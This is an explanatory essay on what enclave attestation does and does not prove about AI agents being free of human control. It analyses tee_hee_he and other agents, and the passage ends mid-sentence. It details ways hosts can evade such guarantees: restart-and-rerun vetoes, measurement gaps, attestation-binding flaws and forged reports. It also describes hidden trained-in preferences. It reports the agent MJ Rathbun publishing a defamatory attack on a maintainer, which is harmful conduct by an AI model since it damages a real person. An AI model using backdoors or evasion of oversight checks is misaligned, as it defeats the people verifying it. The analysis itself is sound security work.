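# What proving no human control does and does not establish about an AI agent

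## Agents that claim no human controls them, and how hardware supports the claim

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses instructions, memory and tools to choose and carry out actions in a loop. Such agents post on social media, trade, book travel and answer customers. The people who launch an agent can usually still change it, overrule it or act in its name. Since 2024, some developers have tried to give up that power in a way that outsiders can check. They run the agent inside protected hardware and publish cryptographic evidence that nobody, including the developers, can steer it.

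### The doubt about who is acting

The demand for such evidence grew out of a suspicion that an account presented as an AI may have a person behind it. That person might choose which of the model's posts to publish, or write them, and readers couldn't tell from the text. The makers of tee_hee_he, an agent that began posting on X (formerly Twitter) in October 2024, called this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden in its cabinet. Nous Research, an AI company whose staff helped build the agent, pointed out that with most AI accounts, the developer also has the password. The developer can therefore post as the agent or delete its posts, and nobody outside can detect it. A promise not to interfere doesn't help much, because someone who has seen a password can't prove they have forgotten it.

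Anyone who knows what a popular agent is about to post can make money by trading ahead of it. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), an interview study of people who build and study agents on blockchains and protected hardware, put the total market capitalisation of such agents at $10 billion by December 2024. Arkham's *Did Someone Bot an AI Bot?* (2024) described a trader who bought $7,500 of a cryptocurrency called RUSSELL two minutes before an AI account, Truth Terminal, posted about a dog of that name. The trader made about $20,000 over the next two hours. According to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024), Truth Terminal's owner admitted that the account often relied on human discretion. The trade is suspicious, but it doesn't establish who wrote the post, because the trader could have acted on a leak of something the model had written or been lucky.

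*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025), a computer-security paper on how to authenticate what agents do, makes a more direct accusation. Its introduction states as fact that developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain. The example is an agent called raiba ai, and the source is a 2024 post on X, credited to Joyce and Slipstream. The paper's reference list describes the post as evidence from the agent's logging system that a developer had impersonated the AI in its messages. One social media post is weak support for that statement, and the case is best read as a specific accusation. It does show that evidence of impersonation would have to come from logs, which an agent's followers don't normally see. The paper is more careful about other developers, who it says "allegedly" manipulated their agents' outputs to advertise tokens or to authorise salary payments.

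The same doubt arose about Moltbook, a forum that admits only AI agents, which opened in January 2026. It drew worldwide attention when its members appeared to found religions and declare hostility to humanity. A software engineer told Daily Dot that owners could tell their agents what to post, and guessed that people had done so for most of the top posts. Daily Dot said his guess could not be verified.

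Li (2026) used the timing of agents' posts to estimate what share were autonomous. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that wakes an agent at regular intervals, so an agent left alone should post at regular intervals too. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each agent's posts by their mean. Gaps of 30, 30, 31 and 29 minutes give a value close to 0, while gaps of 5, 200, 12 and 600 minutes give one above 1. The data covered 55,932 agents and fourteen days of posts and comments. Li classed the 15.3% of active agents that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1.0 as human-influenced.

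Timing is indirect evidence, though. A person can dictate a post and have the agent publish it on schedule, and an agent that responds to incoming messages may post irregularly without anyone directing it. So the percentages are estimates for a population, and a reader can't use them to determine who wrote a particular post.

### The parts of an agent and who holds them

Whether a person controls an agent depends on which of its parts that person can change. Grigor and colleagues define an agent as a core, which is the language model, and a set of tools that the model may call. The core takes the transcript so far and returns an output and a set of tool calls, each giving a tool's name and its input. The surrounding program runs those tools, adds the results to the transcript and passes it back to the core. Anyone who can edit the transcript between two steps, or swap the core for another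 model, can change what the agent does next.

Consider an invented agent that reads applications from eight people and awards one of them a grant of $10,000 (the figures are illustrative). Its parts, and the people who can usually change them, look like this:

| Part | In the grant agent | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that compares the applications | The model provider, and whoever decides which model the program calls |
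| Instructions | The text that sets out the award criteria | The developer and the operator |
| Memory | Stored notes on the applications and on earlier decisions | The operator and the host |
| Program loop | The code that passes text to the model and carries out its choices | The developer, the operator and the host |
| Tools | Functions that open an application or send a payment | The developer, the operator and the companies behind the services |
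| Accounts | The mailbox for applications and the wallet with the grant money | Anyone with the password or key; for the mailbox, also the platform |

The developer is whoever chose the agent's code, model and instructions and launched it. The operator, often the same person, runs it day to day. The host, typically a cloud company, owns or runs the machine the agent runs on. A model provider serves the language model over the internet, and a platform, such as X or an email service, runs the accounts the agent acts through. The counterpart is the person or other agent that must decide whether to deal with the first agent. In this case, the counterpart is one of the eight applicants.

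Agent owners usually pay for every call to the model, as Hu and colleagues note, and can stop the agent by stopping payment. The model provider can halt it just as suddenly by banning the account or retiring the model. A developer can avoid relying on a provider by using an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may download and run, but then whoever runs the machine also controls the model.

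The host has the broadest control over the agent, and Grigor and colleagues treat it as the main adversary. They define the host as whoever controls the running program, which in a small project is the operator. A malicious host can replace the model, tamper with its inputs, invent outputs, or suppress real ones it dislikes. The grant agent's host, for example, could run the whole selection five times and publish only the run in which a friend wins, and the model would still have written every word of the published decision.

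In 2026, an agent named MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, after the agent's code was rejected. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator later came forward, still anonymously, and called the project a "social experiment". According to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and had switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it did. The operator also kept it running for six days after the attack appeared. An operator who has to explain a damaging article may have a reason to overstate the agent's independence, just as a developer selling an AI personality does.

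Marketing an agent as "autonomous" does not establish that no human controls it. Grigor and colleagues compared seven platforms that market agents this way. The operator controls execution on four of them, and the researchers credit none of the seven with autonomy independent of the host.

### Enclaves, measurement and attestation

Hardware can remove some of these parts from human control. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of a computer that the processor isolates so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter what runs in it. An administrator can ordinarily read and change any program's memory, but the processor blocks both the administrator and the operating system from accessing an enclave's memory. TDX, Intel's version for whole virtual machines, is the one tee_hee_he used.

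An enclave lets a program keep a secret from its makers. The program can generate a new password inside the enclave, set it on an account, and never output it. It can also generate a cryptocurrency wallet's private key there and never output it.

An enclave can also limit what a person can do. Flashbots (2024), a research organisation that works on the Ethereum blockchain, described a stunt from early October 2024 in which a member of a fan community was allowed to post from the X account of Bobu, a popular digital collectible. The permission that X grants to outside programs did not limit the number of posts, but the program in the enclave held that permission and allowed the member at most one.

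Isolation alone doesn't convince anyone at a distance, because an applicant can't look inside a data centre, and a developer could run an ordinary program on an ordinary machine and call it an enclave. Attestation addresses this problem in four steps.

1. The developer publishes the agent's code and settings, with directions for building from them the exact file that will run.
2. As the machine loads that file into the enclave, the hardware computes the file's measurement. This is a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the whole file. The same file always gives the same hash, a change of one letter gives a quite different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches.
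3. The hardware places the measurement in a record, called a quote, and signs it. The signing key has certificates that lead back to the manufacturer.
4. The counterpart checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key, builds the file from the published code, computes its hash, and compares the result with the measurement in the quote.

Suppose the published code of the grant agent has the hash 9c41…e07b (an invented value, shortened here). An applicant requests the quote and finds the same hash, so the enclave loaded the published file. If the developer had secretly added the line "prefer applicant 3" to the instructions before launch, the quote would contain a different hash, such as 52fa…1d88. The applicant would know that the running agent was not the published one, but could not tell from the hash what the developer had changed.

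If the developer had put the same line in the published version, the two hashes would match. A match identifies the code but doesn't show whether it is any good, so somebody still has to read it. Phala, which supplies the software framework on which tee_hee_he ran, says a checker needs to establish that the hardware is genuine, that the virtual machine started from a known good disk image, that it has no back door, and that after starting it loads the right program and does nothing else. The manufacturer's signature confirms that the hardware is genuine, but no signature can establish that the software has no back door, so a competent person has to look for one.

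Two other fields in the quote matter to a counterpart. One describes the hardware's configuration, which shows whether its firmware is up to date with a version known to be secure. The program fills in the other, which Nous Research calls the user report data. The grant agent could put its wallet's public key there. Without some link between the quote and the wallet, a developer could show a genuine quote from an enclave but pay the grant from a wallet they control.

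The host can still cut the machine's power or block the agent's messages, and Grigor and colleagues exclude such interference from their guarantees.

### What tee_hee_he was for

Members of Flashbots, Nous Research and a project called Teleport built tee_hee_he to show that a developer could hand an account over to an agent and prove it. Their stated aim was to prove that no human controlled the agent, apart from setting up the system. The agent had an Ethereum wallet and its own X account, on which it posted every thirty minutes. Its program loop, memory and account credentials were inside the enclave, but the language model ran elsewhere, which the makers disclosed along with other exceptions. Nous Research went much further, saying of any AI that lacks an attestation of exclusive ownership over its accounts, "it's not an agent, it's just a sophisticated puppet". Oasis' *The Agentic Web*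 calls tee_hee_he the first provably autonomous agent in such an environment, though Oasis sells enclave-based computing and has an interest in the category.

That goes too far, because a developer who never touches an agent after launch has left it alone whether or not an attestation quote proves it. The same post concedes this when it says that Truth Terminal may have a "freedom-loving parent" but that people can't verify it. Without attestation, outsiders lack grounds for believing the developer. Attestation doesn't by itself show that an agent isn't a "puppet", since the people who set it up chose its model and wrote its instructions.

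An applicant to the grant agent might run every check that the makers of tee_hee_he recommend. She verifies the manufacturer's signature, builds the program from its published code, finds that the hashes match, and sees that the wallet's public key is in the quote. The proof checks out, but she still has to work out what it establishes before she decides whether to apply and accept the result.

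## Separating the four claims inside "no human control"

The applicant's checks establish that a genuine enclave loaded a known program. The claim that no human controls the agent goes further, and it can mean at least four things: that outsiders can't read the agent's secrets, that nobody can alter its code, that nothing the operator does after launch affects the agent, or that no person's choices affect it at all.

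Nous Research's post about tee_hee_he switches between these meanings. It lists confidentiality, integrity and attestation as security guarantees, but not non-interference, although it presents the agent as free of human meddling. Elsewhere, the post provides some of the missing support by stating that the virtual machine has no administrator login and no server for remote access. But those are facts about this particular program, and the same enclave would have protected a program with an administrator login equally well.

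### The definitions in words and symbols

The four claims need separate names:

- Confidentiality: outsiders cannot read the agent's secrets, such as its keys and passwords.
- Integrity: the agent's code and data change only as the measured code allows.
- Non-interference after launch: nothing the operator does after launch changes what the agent does, apart from exceptions stated in advance.
- Absence of influence: no person's choices, before or after launch, make any difference to what the agent does.

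Confidentiality and integrity are two of three standard properties in computer security. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that combines AI with blockchains and trusted hardware, gives availability as the third. Availability means that the program stays up and reachable, and an enclave can't guarantee it.

Symbols make it easier to see where the claims differ. Let *Y* be the agent's behaviour, meaning everything it does that a counterpart can observe. For the grant agent, that is the published decision and the payment. Four things can affect *Y*:

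- *d*, the design: everything the developer settled before launch, including the code, the model, the instructions and the starting memory
- *x*, the declared inputs: whatever the published program is supposed to read and act on, here the eight applications
- *u*, the operator's actions after launch, other than sending declared inputs
- *r*, chance: the random draws that a language model makes as it picks each word

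In short, *Y* = f(*d*, *x*, *u*, *r*). Because of *r*, the agent may choose different winners on two runs with the same design, applications and operator actions. The useful comparison is therefore between the odds of each award. Write P(*Y*; *d*, *x*, *u*) for those odds when the design, inputs and operator actions are set to *d*, *x* and *u*. Non-interference after launch then requires, for the design that the developer launched and for every set of inputs *x*, that

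P(*Y*; *d*, *x*, *u*) = P(*Y*; *d*, *x*, *u*′) for all operator actions *u* and *u*′.

Doing nothing is one possible value of *u*, so everything else the operator might do has to leave the odds where doing nothing would leave them. Absence of influence requires the same of the design and the inputs:

P(*Y*; *d*, *x*, *u*) = P(*Y*; *d*′, *x*′, *u*′) for all designs, inputs and operator actions.

(An input that no person chose, such as a thermometer reading, could still make a difference. The grant agent has no such inputs.)

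For confidentiality, let *k* be a secret and *V* everything outsiders can see. The strictest requirement is that P(*V*; *k*) = P(*V*; *k*′) for any two possible secrets *k* and *k*′, so the probability of what outsiders see doesn't depend on the secret. The key to a cryptocurrency wallet can't satisfy this, because the wallet's public key depends on the private one. In that case, cryptography offers weaker protection that is good enough in practice, because nobody knows a feasible way to compute *k* from *V*.

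Let *s* be the agent's code and data at some step, *i* the input that arrives, and F the rule set by the measured code. Integrity requires the next state to always be F(*s*, *i*, *r*). The formula doesn't restrict who may send *i*. If the measured code accepts orders from the operator, obeying them is part of F and therefore consistent with integrity.

### Integrity and the standard it refers to

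The best-known treatment of integrity is Biba's model, from MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Under the report's definition, a system has integrity if one can trust it to "adhere to a well-defined code of behavior", whether or not that code is good. The report assumes that someone outside the system has already determined that the program behaves properly, and it addresses how to keep an attacker from corrupting the program afterwards.

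MITRE divided threats to integrity into external and internal ones. An external threat comes from another program, which might overwrite a file or supply a malicious subroutine. An internal threat comes from the program's own code, because its author was malicious or, more probably, made a mistake. The report left internal threats to program verification because access rules generally can't address them. An enclave doesn't address them either, so someone has to read the grant agent's code.

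Biba defines integrity by what the creator intended, whereas the measurement in an attestation identifies what the creator wrote. If a typing error in the published code makes the grant agent pay $1,000 instead of $10,000, the agent still has integrity in the attested sense, because the error is in the measured file, but it would fail Biba's initial check of proper behaviour.

Allen and colleagues also distinguish computational integrity from data integrity. Computational integrity means that the stated program produced the output from the stated input. Data integrity means that the program fetched its data from the stated source. In their example, trusted hardware can show that a report of rain came from a weather website, but can't show that it is raining. Similarly, the grant agent could prove that eight applications came from its mailbox, but this would not establish whether the applicants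 told the truth.

### Where non-interference comes from

Non-interference dates from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. They wanted a definition of security for systems that many people share, such as military computers whose users have different clearances. A group of users G does not interfere with a group H, in their definition, if nothing that G does has any effect on what H can see. The test works like this:

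1. Take any sequence of commands that the machine might receive from all its users.
2. Make a second sequence by deleting every command that came from G.
3. Run the machine on each sequence from the same starting state.
4. Compare what the members of H see at the end.

G does not interfere with H if removing G's actions from any possible sequence never changes what H sees. In one possible sequence for the grant agent, applicant 1 applies, the operator restarts the machine, applicant 2 applies, the operator sends the message "prefer applicant 2", and so on until the award. Removing the operator's actions leaves only the applications, and applicants must see the same award either way.

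Nobody can run every possible sequence of actions, so a proof has to work with single steps. Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992) gives three sufficient conditions, which rely on sorting the machine's states into groups that look the same to the applicants. First, states that look the same must give the applicants the same outputs. Second, the same action, taken in two states that look the same, must lead to two states that look the same. Third, an operator's action must always lead to a state that looks the same as the one before it. If all three hold, it follows by induction on the length of the sequence that no series of operator actions can ever become visible to the applicants. A command that lets the operator name the winner violates the third condition.

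These proofs concern deterministic machines, which always respond to the same commands in the same way. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, which is why the formula above compares odds. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, proved a probabilistic version for a small programming language in which agents can prompt a language model and write and run code. Every value carries a label recording, for instance, whether it is secret or came from an untrusted source. The theorem covers every program in the language, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified it.

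Most real systems need exceptions to non-interference. Goguen and Meseguer allowed for them by attaching a condition: G does not interfere with H as long as the condition holds. tee_hee_he needs such a condition because its makers programmed it to print the account's credentials to a log seven days after launch, so that the administrators could recover the account or pass it to a new AI. The design could therefore support a claim of non-interference only for those seven days, a limit the makers disclosed.

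Exceptions are harder to define when the operator may act only through an approved route. Suppose the operator may change the award criteria, but only by publishing the change for all eight applicants to read before it takes effect. Deleting every operator action from the sequence would delete the approved changes too. Rushby reports that Goguen and Meseguer's original method for such cases was incorrect, and credits Haigh and Young with the first satisfactory one. In their version, an operator's action may make a difference only if a later action by the approved intermediary passes it on. Rushby argues that their theorem for proving this property was also wrong, and he used a proof-checking program to verify his replacement. Since even specialists made these mistakes, a developer who promises "no interference except through our update process" should describe that process exactly.

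The mathematics also can't settle what should count as *u* and *Y*. Goguen and Meseguer describe four stages: find out what the users need, express it as a formal requirement, model the system, and prove that the model meets the requirement. They regard only the proof as purely mathematical. If an applicant needs the money by the end of the month, *Y* has to include the payment date, so an operator who can delay payments interferes. They also meant their approach to cover systems with manual parts, so a clerk who releases the payment by hand belongs in the model.

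### A host who can only switch the agent off

Taken literally, non-interference fails for every agent in an enclave when the operator is also the host, because the operator can change the agent's behavior by turning the machine off. Nous Research acknowledged this when it said that an administrator could not influence the agent "except by stopping the VM entirely".

The literature on leaking secrets has a similar problem, since a program can reveal something merely by failing to finish. The usual response is to require only a weaker property, termination-insensitive non-interference. *Sheaf semantics of termination-insensitive noninterference* (2022) defines this property as allowing leaks through halting but not through the value the program returns. Hunt, Sands and Stucki (2022), in *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information*, give the example of a program that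 finishes only if a secret number is zero or less. Anyone who sees it finish learns that the number is not positive, but the program still satisfies the weaker property.

*Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (2015) puts the leak at one bit, whether the program ended, when an observer sees only the start and the end. Programs with intermediate outputs may leak more. For example, a host could have let tee_hee_he run until it posted something convenient, then stopped it so that this was its last post.

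Repeated runs leak much more information. Garby and colleagues found this weakness in CaMeL, a system that protects agents from instructions hidden in the data they read. Each run reveals one bit, namely whether the security policy blocked it. An ordinary retry loop surrounds the protected part, so an attacker can rerun it repeatedly and extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

Restarts would likewise let the grant agent's host rerun the selection until a friend wins, provided that the host can see each result before deciding whether to restart. For illustration, if the model is equally likely to pick each of the eight applicants, the friend has a 12.5% chance of winning a single run and a 1 − (7/8)⁵, or about 49%, chance of winning at least one of five.

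Comparing only the runs that finish doesn't fix the definition. If the host allows a single run and stops it unless the friend has won, the friend wins every run that finishes. A better rule for the grant agent is that stopping it may lower the chance of an award but never raise it:

P(*Y* = *y*; *d*, *x*, *u*) ≤ P(*Y* = *y*; *d*, *x*, nothing) for every winner *y*,

where *u* may be a plan, such as "stop unless my friend wins". The single run satisfies this rule, because the friend's chance is still 12.5% and nobody gets the money the rest of the time. The five runs violate it. An applicant who hears that the host can "only" switch the agent off should therefore ask whether the host can also restart it and whether the host sees the result first. A host who sees the result but can't restart still has a veto.

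### Why none of the claims yields the next

Keeping an agent's memory secret doesn't guarantee that its code is unaltered. Encryption can make the memory unreadable to the host, but the host can still overwrite it with garbage or an older copy unless something also checks its contents.

Unaltered code doesn't require secrecy either. A smart contract is a program that many computers on a blockchain network run, agreeing on the result. Blockchains are designed to make such programs run correctly, but Allen and colleagues point out that they don't keep anything confidential on their own. A contract written to pay $10,000 to whichever applicant has the most votes on Friday would do so in public view. It couldn't keep a mailbox password secret, because anyone could read what it stores.

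An agent can have both secrecy and unaltered code and still take orders. Suppose the grant agent's published program lets the operator name the winner in a signed message. The enclave keeps the wallet's key secret, the code never changes, and the applicant finds that the hashes match. The operator can still send "applicant 5", and applicant 5 gets the money. This doesn't breach the enclave's security, because the measured program allows it. Goguen and Meseguer describe a similar, legitimate arrangement in which only a Security Officer's commands can change what other users may do.

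Deleting that line could achieve non-interference, but the developer may still have determined everything the agent does. For example, a developer could write thirty messages before launch and have a bot post one a day. If the bot's program runs in an enclave and accepts no commands, nobody can change the messages, but the developer still wrote all of them. Similarly, the grant agent's program could ignore the applications and pay applicant 3.

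Some implications do hold in the other direction. Absence of influence implies non-interference, because if nobody's choices made a difference, the operator's wouldn't either. Non-interference also requires integrity, at least against the operator, because an operator who can rewrite the code can change what the agent does. It requires confidentiality only where a secret gives its holder power over *Y*, as the password to an agent's X account does. A smart contract that accepts no commands from its owner has no password to steal. For the applicant, proof that the operator holds the wallet's key is enough to refute non-interference, but proof that the operator doesn't hold it leaves the question open.

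### Three bits from the developer and none from the operator

Information theory can measure the difference between non-interference and absence of influence in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of eight equally likely applicants takes three such answers, since log₂ 8 = 3.

Suppose the developer knows the eight names before launch, secretly picks one at random, and trains a preference for that person into the model, where someone reading the code wouldn't notice it. The agent then always chooses that applicant. Let *D* be the developer's pick. The information that the award carries about the pick is

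I(*D*; *Y*) = H(*D*) − H(*D* given *Y*) = 3 − 0 = 3 bits,

where H(*D*) is the uncertainty about the pick before the award, and H(*D* given *Y*) is what remains afterwards. The award tells an observer who knows of the scheme exactly whom the developer picked. It carries 0 bits about the operator's later actions, because the same applicant wins whatever the operator does. Both figures describe one agent, whose attestation is valid.

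The award must carry 0 bits about the operator's actions however the operator might behave. If the program had a command for naming the winner and the operator never used it, the award would also carry 0 bits about the operator's actions, because there were none. That would show only that the operator did not interfere, while non-interference by definition requires that the operator could not have interfered through any available action.

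A weaker preference gives a smaller figure for the developer. If the favoured applicant wins half the time and each of the other seven wins one time in fourteen, the award carries about 0.6 bits of information about the developer's pick. Even so, the favoured applicant's chance has risen from 12.5% to 50%. The figure measures how much an observer could learn from one award about the developer's choice, not how unfair that choice was to the other seven.

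### Why a useful agent cannot be free of influence

Nothing that people build can be free of its developer's influence. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* argued that a proper treatment of causes requires counting programs as explicit inputs to a system, which is why the formula includes *d*. Goguen and Meseguer's test compares sequences of commands on a given machine, so it doesn't account for the choice of machine. A system can pass their test perfectly even when its developer decides everything, as with the thirty-message bot. Even an agent that draws lots among the eight applicants does so because its developer chose a lottery and gave each applicant the same chance.

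The agent can be free from the influence of its inputs, but then it is useless for its job. Suppose each of the eight applicants is equally likely to be the best, and the agent picks applicant *i* with some fixed probability *qᵢ*, whatever the applications contain. Its chance of picking the best applicant is (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*₈) × 1/8. The probabilities add up to 1, so this chance is 1/8 whatever their individual values. To do better, the agent has to let the applications affect the award, which means the applicants influence the award.

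Biba's model leads to the same difficulty. One of its rules, the low-water-mark policy, assigns a level of integrity to every program and file. A program may modify only files at or below its own level, and whenever it reads something of a lower level, its own level falls to match. The MITRE report proves that information can then never pass from a lower level to a higher one. In the grant agent, the wallet would have a high level and a stranger's application a low one. After opening the first application, the agent would fall to that low level and could no longer pay anyone. The report acknowledges that a program under this rule can lock itself out of files it needs, and that the only remedy is to start again. The stricter rule usually known as Biba's model fixes the levels and forbids a program to read anything below its own, so the agent couldn't open the applications.

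An applicant can sensibly ask that influence reach the award only through known routes. Rushby gives the example of a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. The body of each message must pass through the encryption unit, the address goes through a bypass because the network has to read it, and nothing may travel any other way. A similar specification for the grant agent would let applicants affect the award through what they write about their projects, let the developer affect it through the published criteria, and give the operator no route.

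Software can enforce some limits of this kind. Garby and colleagues built an agent in their language and tested it on a standard set of banking tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. The agent's tools check the labels before they act, and the agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. It still read the untrusted data and used it in its tasks.

### Two senses of autonomy

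Marketing for agents usually promises "autonomy", a word with at least two meanings that cut across the four claims. In their survey, Allen and colleagues distinguish intelligence autonomy from execution autonomy. Intelligence autonomy, the usual sense in AI, means that a system acts on its own perception, learning and experience rather than strictly following rules programmed in advance. Execution autonomy, which people tend to mean when they call a smart contract autonomous, is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. Allen and colleagues judge that today's agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but not necessarily execution autonomy, since an administrator can shut down the servers they run on.

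In the symbols used here, execution autonomy concerns *u*. It is close to integrity and non-interference combined, but it also requires resistance to shutdown. tee_hee_he did not meet that requirement, even while its makers could not access its account. Intelligence autonomy concerns how the agent gets from *x* to *Y*, especially whether the developer wrote the response to each input in advance.

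An agent can have execution autonomy without intelligence autonomy, or the reverse. The bot with thirty prewritten messages has no intelligence autonomy, but running it in an enclave would give it much of what execution autonomy requires. A grant agent on the developer's laptop may weigh applications in ways that nobody programmed, while the developer can overrule it at any moment. Neither kind of autonomy rules out influence. A model with a trained-in preference can read all eight applications, compare them, write sensible-looking reasons and still choose the developer's favourite.

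The survey distinguishes both kinds from automation. Companies that sell wallets for agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. Allen and colleagues reply that a wallet makes an agent neither more intelligent nor harder to shut down. It lets the agent make payments without a person approving each one, and an ordinary bank's software interface can do that too. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses "autonomy" in a sense closer to automation, meaning the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. A developer can give an agent this kind of autonomy and still control it completely.

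Hu and colleagues distinguish autonomy from sovereignty. An autonomous agent decides and acts without continuous oversight, but a higher power may still be able to take control of it. A sovereign agent operates where no higher power can override its decisions. They present Truth Terminal as the first self-sovereign agent, but it fits the definition poorly, given the human discretion its owner admitted to.

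An applicant can't tell from any of these labels which of the four claims a developer has evidence for. The table shows what she would get from each claim if it were true of the grant agent.

| Claim | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | An outsider reading the wallet's key or the mailbox password | Altered code, orders from the operator, and preferences built in before launch |
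| Integrity | Any change to code or data that the measured program doesn't provide for | Secrets that others can read, operator commands that the program accepts, and mistakes or preferences in the program itself |
| Non-interference after launch | Any operator action that changes the odds of an award, apart from the stated exceptions | Everything the developer settled before launch, the content of the applications (including any that the operator sends), and the exceptions, which usually include switching the agent off |
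| Absence of influence | Any effect of any person's choices, including the developer's criteria and the applicants' own words | Chance, and inputs that no person chose; no agent that people build can satisfy this claim |

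## Checking that nobody can interfere after launch

No field in an attestation establishes non-interference, so the applicant has to work towards it. She reads the attestation to learn which program is running, lists every channel (any route by which a person's action can affect the agent's behaviour), and writes down the claim with any remaining exceptions. tee_hee_he is a useful practice case because its makers published how they set it up and what they left open.

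### Reading the attestation field by field

Nous Research names four important fields in a quote from Intel's TDX hardware:

| Field | Contents | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement (MRTD) | A hash of the virtual machine's image and the settings passed to it at startup | Whether the published files give the same hash, and whether the hash covers the agent itself |
| User report data | Whatever the program chooses to write there | Whether it names the account, wallet or connection that the applicant will deal with |
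| Hardware configuration | The firmware version | Whether the manufacturer has since fixed a flaw in that version |
| Signature chain | Certificates that lead back to Intel's public key | Whether the signatures are valid and Intel still stands by the certificates |

The measurement may cover less than the applicant expects. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses enclaves, compares the large cloud companies. On Microsoft's cloud, the main TDX measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's own software beneath the customer's system. Google signs the measurement of its startup firmware but keeps the source code private, so nobody outside can rebuild the file. Google's cloud also passes each virtual machine configuration tables, which can contain code that the machine runs with access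 to all its memory. Google publishes no signed values to compare these tables with. The host could use a gap like this to add instructions without changing the hash that the applicant checked.

tee_hee_he's program was a container (a package holding an application and the files it needs) inside a virtual machine built with Phala's framework, dstack. A checker therefore has to match the container as well as the virtual machine. Nous Research's post still has the placeholder "TODO" where it should give the locations of the quote, the container and the virtual machine image, so a checker has to find them elsewhere.

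An attestation also describes a single moment. The signature on last month's quote may still verify today, even if the operator has since shut that program down and started another. The applicant can guard against this by sending the agent a random number and asking for a new quote with that number in the user report data. A quote containing the number must be newer than her request, whereas one that the developer posts on a website may be out of date.

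tee_hee_he's makers used the timing of the quote as evidence. The program requested it immediately after resetting the account's password, and wrote the account's name into the user report data. The argument goes like this:

1. Intel's signature shows that genuine TDX hardware produced the quote.
2. The measurement shows that the published program was running on that hardware.
3. The published program puts the account's name in a quote only after changing the password to one it has generated itself.
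4. So by the time a quote with that name existed, the program had already taken over the account.

If the program had requested the quote before the reset, all four fields could have looked the same while the developers still knew the password. The hardware can't confirm the third step, so someone has to confirm it by reading the code.

The applicant also needs to know that she is talking to the machine she checked. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption that websites use. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and in all of them an attacker could let the client verify a legitimate server and then divert the client's data to a compromised machine. This could expose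 her application. The payment is safer, because the public key in the quote identifies the wallet regardless of which machine she was connected to.

Old firmware can make every other field in an attestation quote unreliable. A flaw disclosed in April 2026 let a malicious host forge attestation reports on AMD servers without physical access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the firmware updates that address it, and Intel has issued updates for a 2026 flaw in its TDX software. A quote from a machine without these updates is weak evidence that whoever runs the machine cannot interfere.

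Even the firmware version in a report can be false. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret each chip uses to derive its report-signing keys. Someone with that secret could sign a report that falsely claims the firmware is current.

### Listing every channel

The claim that nobody can interfere is false if the applicant has overlooked even one channel that allows it. Goguen and Meseguer could test a machine against every possible sequence of commands because their model defined the commands in advance. The applicant has no such list, so she has to compile one. She can take each part of the agent in turn (model, instructions, memory, program loop, tools and accounts) and ask who can read, change, replace or stop it. Then she looks for whatever blocks that access.

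Accounts take the most work, because platforms usually offer several ways in. tee_hee_he's makers dealt with five for the X account:

- The password: the program generated a new one inside the enclave.
- A reset by phone: the program deleted any linked phone number.
- A reset by email: the program linked the account to a mailbox whose password it had already changed, after checking that the mailbox had no recovery options.
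- Connected apps: an app that someone authorised earlier might still be able to post, so the program removed them all.
- Open sessions: a browser that is already logged in might stay logged in, so the program ended every existing session.

The program secured the mailbox before the X account, which was sensible, since anyone who can read the mailbox can reset the X password.

The makers' list leaves out the companies behind the accounts. The mailbox was with Cock.li, an email service they chose because it allows accounts without a recovery address. An email provider can normally read incoming mail, so someone at Cock.li might have been able to request a password reset for the X account and follow the link. Nothing in the makers' description suggests this happened. They say they trusted OpenRouter, which passes requests to language models, but never mention having to trust Cock.li or X.

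Four channels are likely to appear on the list for almost any agent:

- Updates: if the developer can install a new version, the claim holds only until the next one, unless the measured code restricts what an update may change.
- Platform recovery: a platform can reset a password or hand an account back to a person, so the claim doesn't cover the platform's staff or anyone who can persuade them.
- Outside model providers: a provider can swap the model or alter its answers without touching the enclave, so the claim covers the program loop but not the text it acts on.
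- The host's off switch: the host can choose when the agent stops, and Google, in a security review of TDX, notes that preventing this is not among the hardware's security objectives.

No test can prove a list like this complete, but independent reviews can give a rough estimate of how many channels are missing. Suppose one reviewer finds eight channels in the grant agent and another finds six, with four in common. Together they have found ten. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's eight. If she found half of all the channels, there are about twelve in total, and about two remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers will tend to find the obvious channels.

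### The claim that tee_hee_he's evidence supports

tee_hee_he's makers wrote that they "truly cannot tamper with or modify this AI". Their evidence supports a longer and weaker statement:

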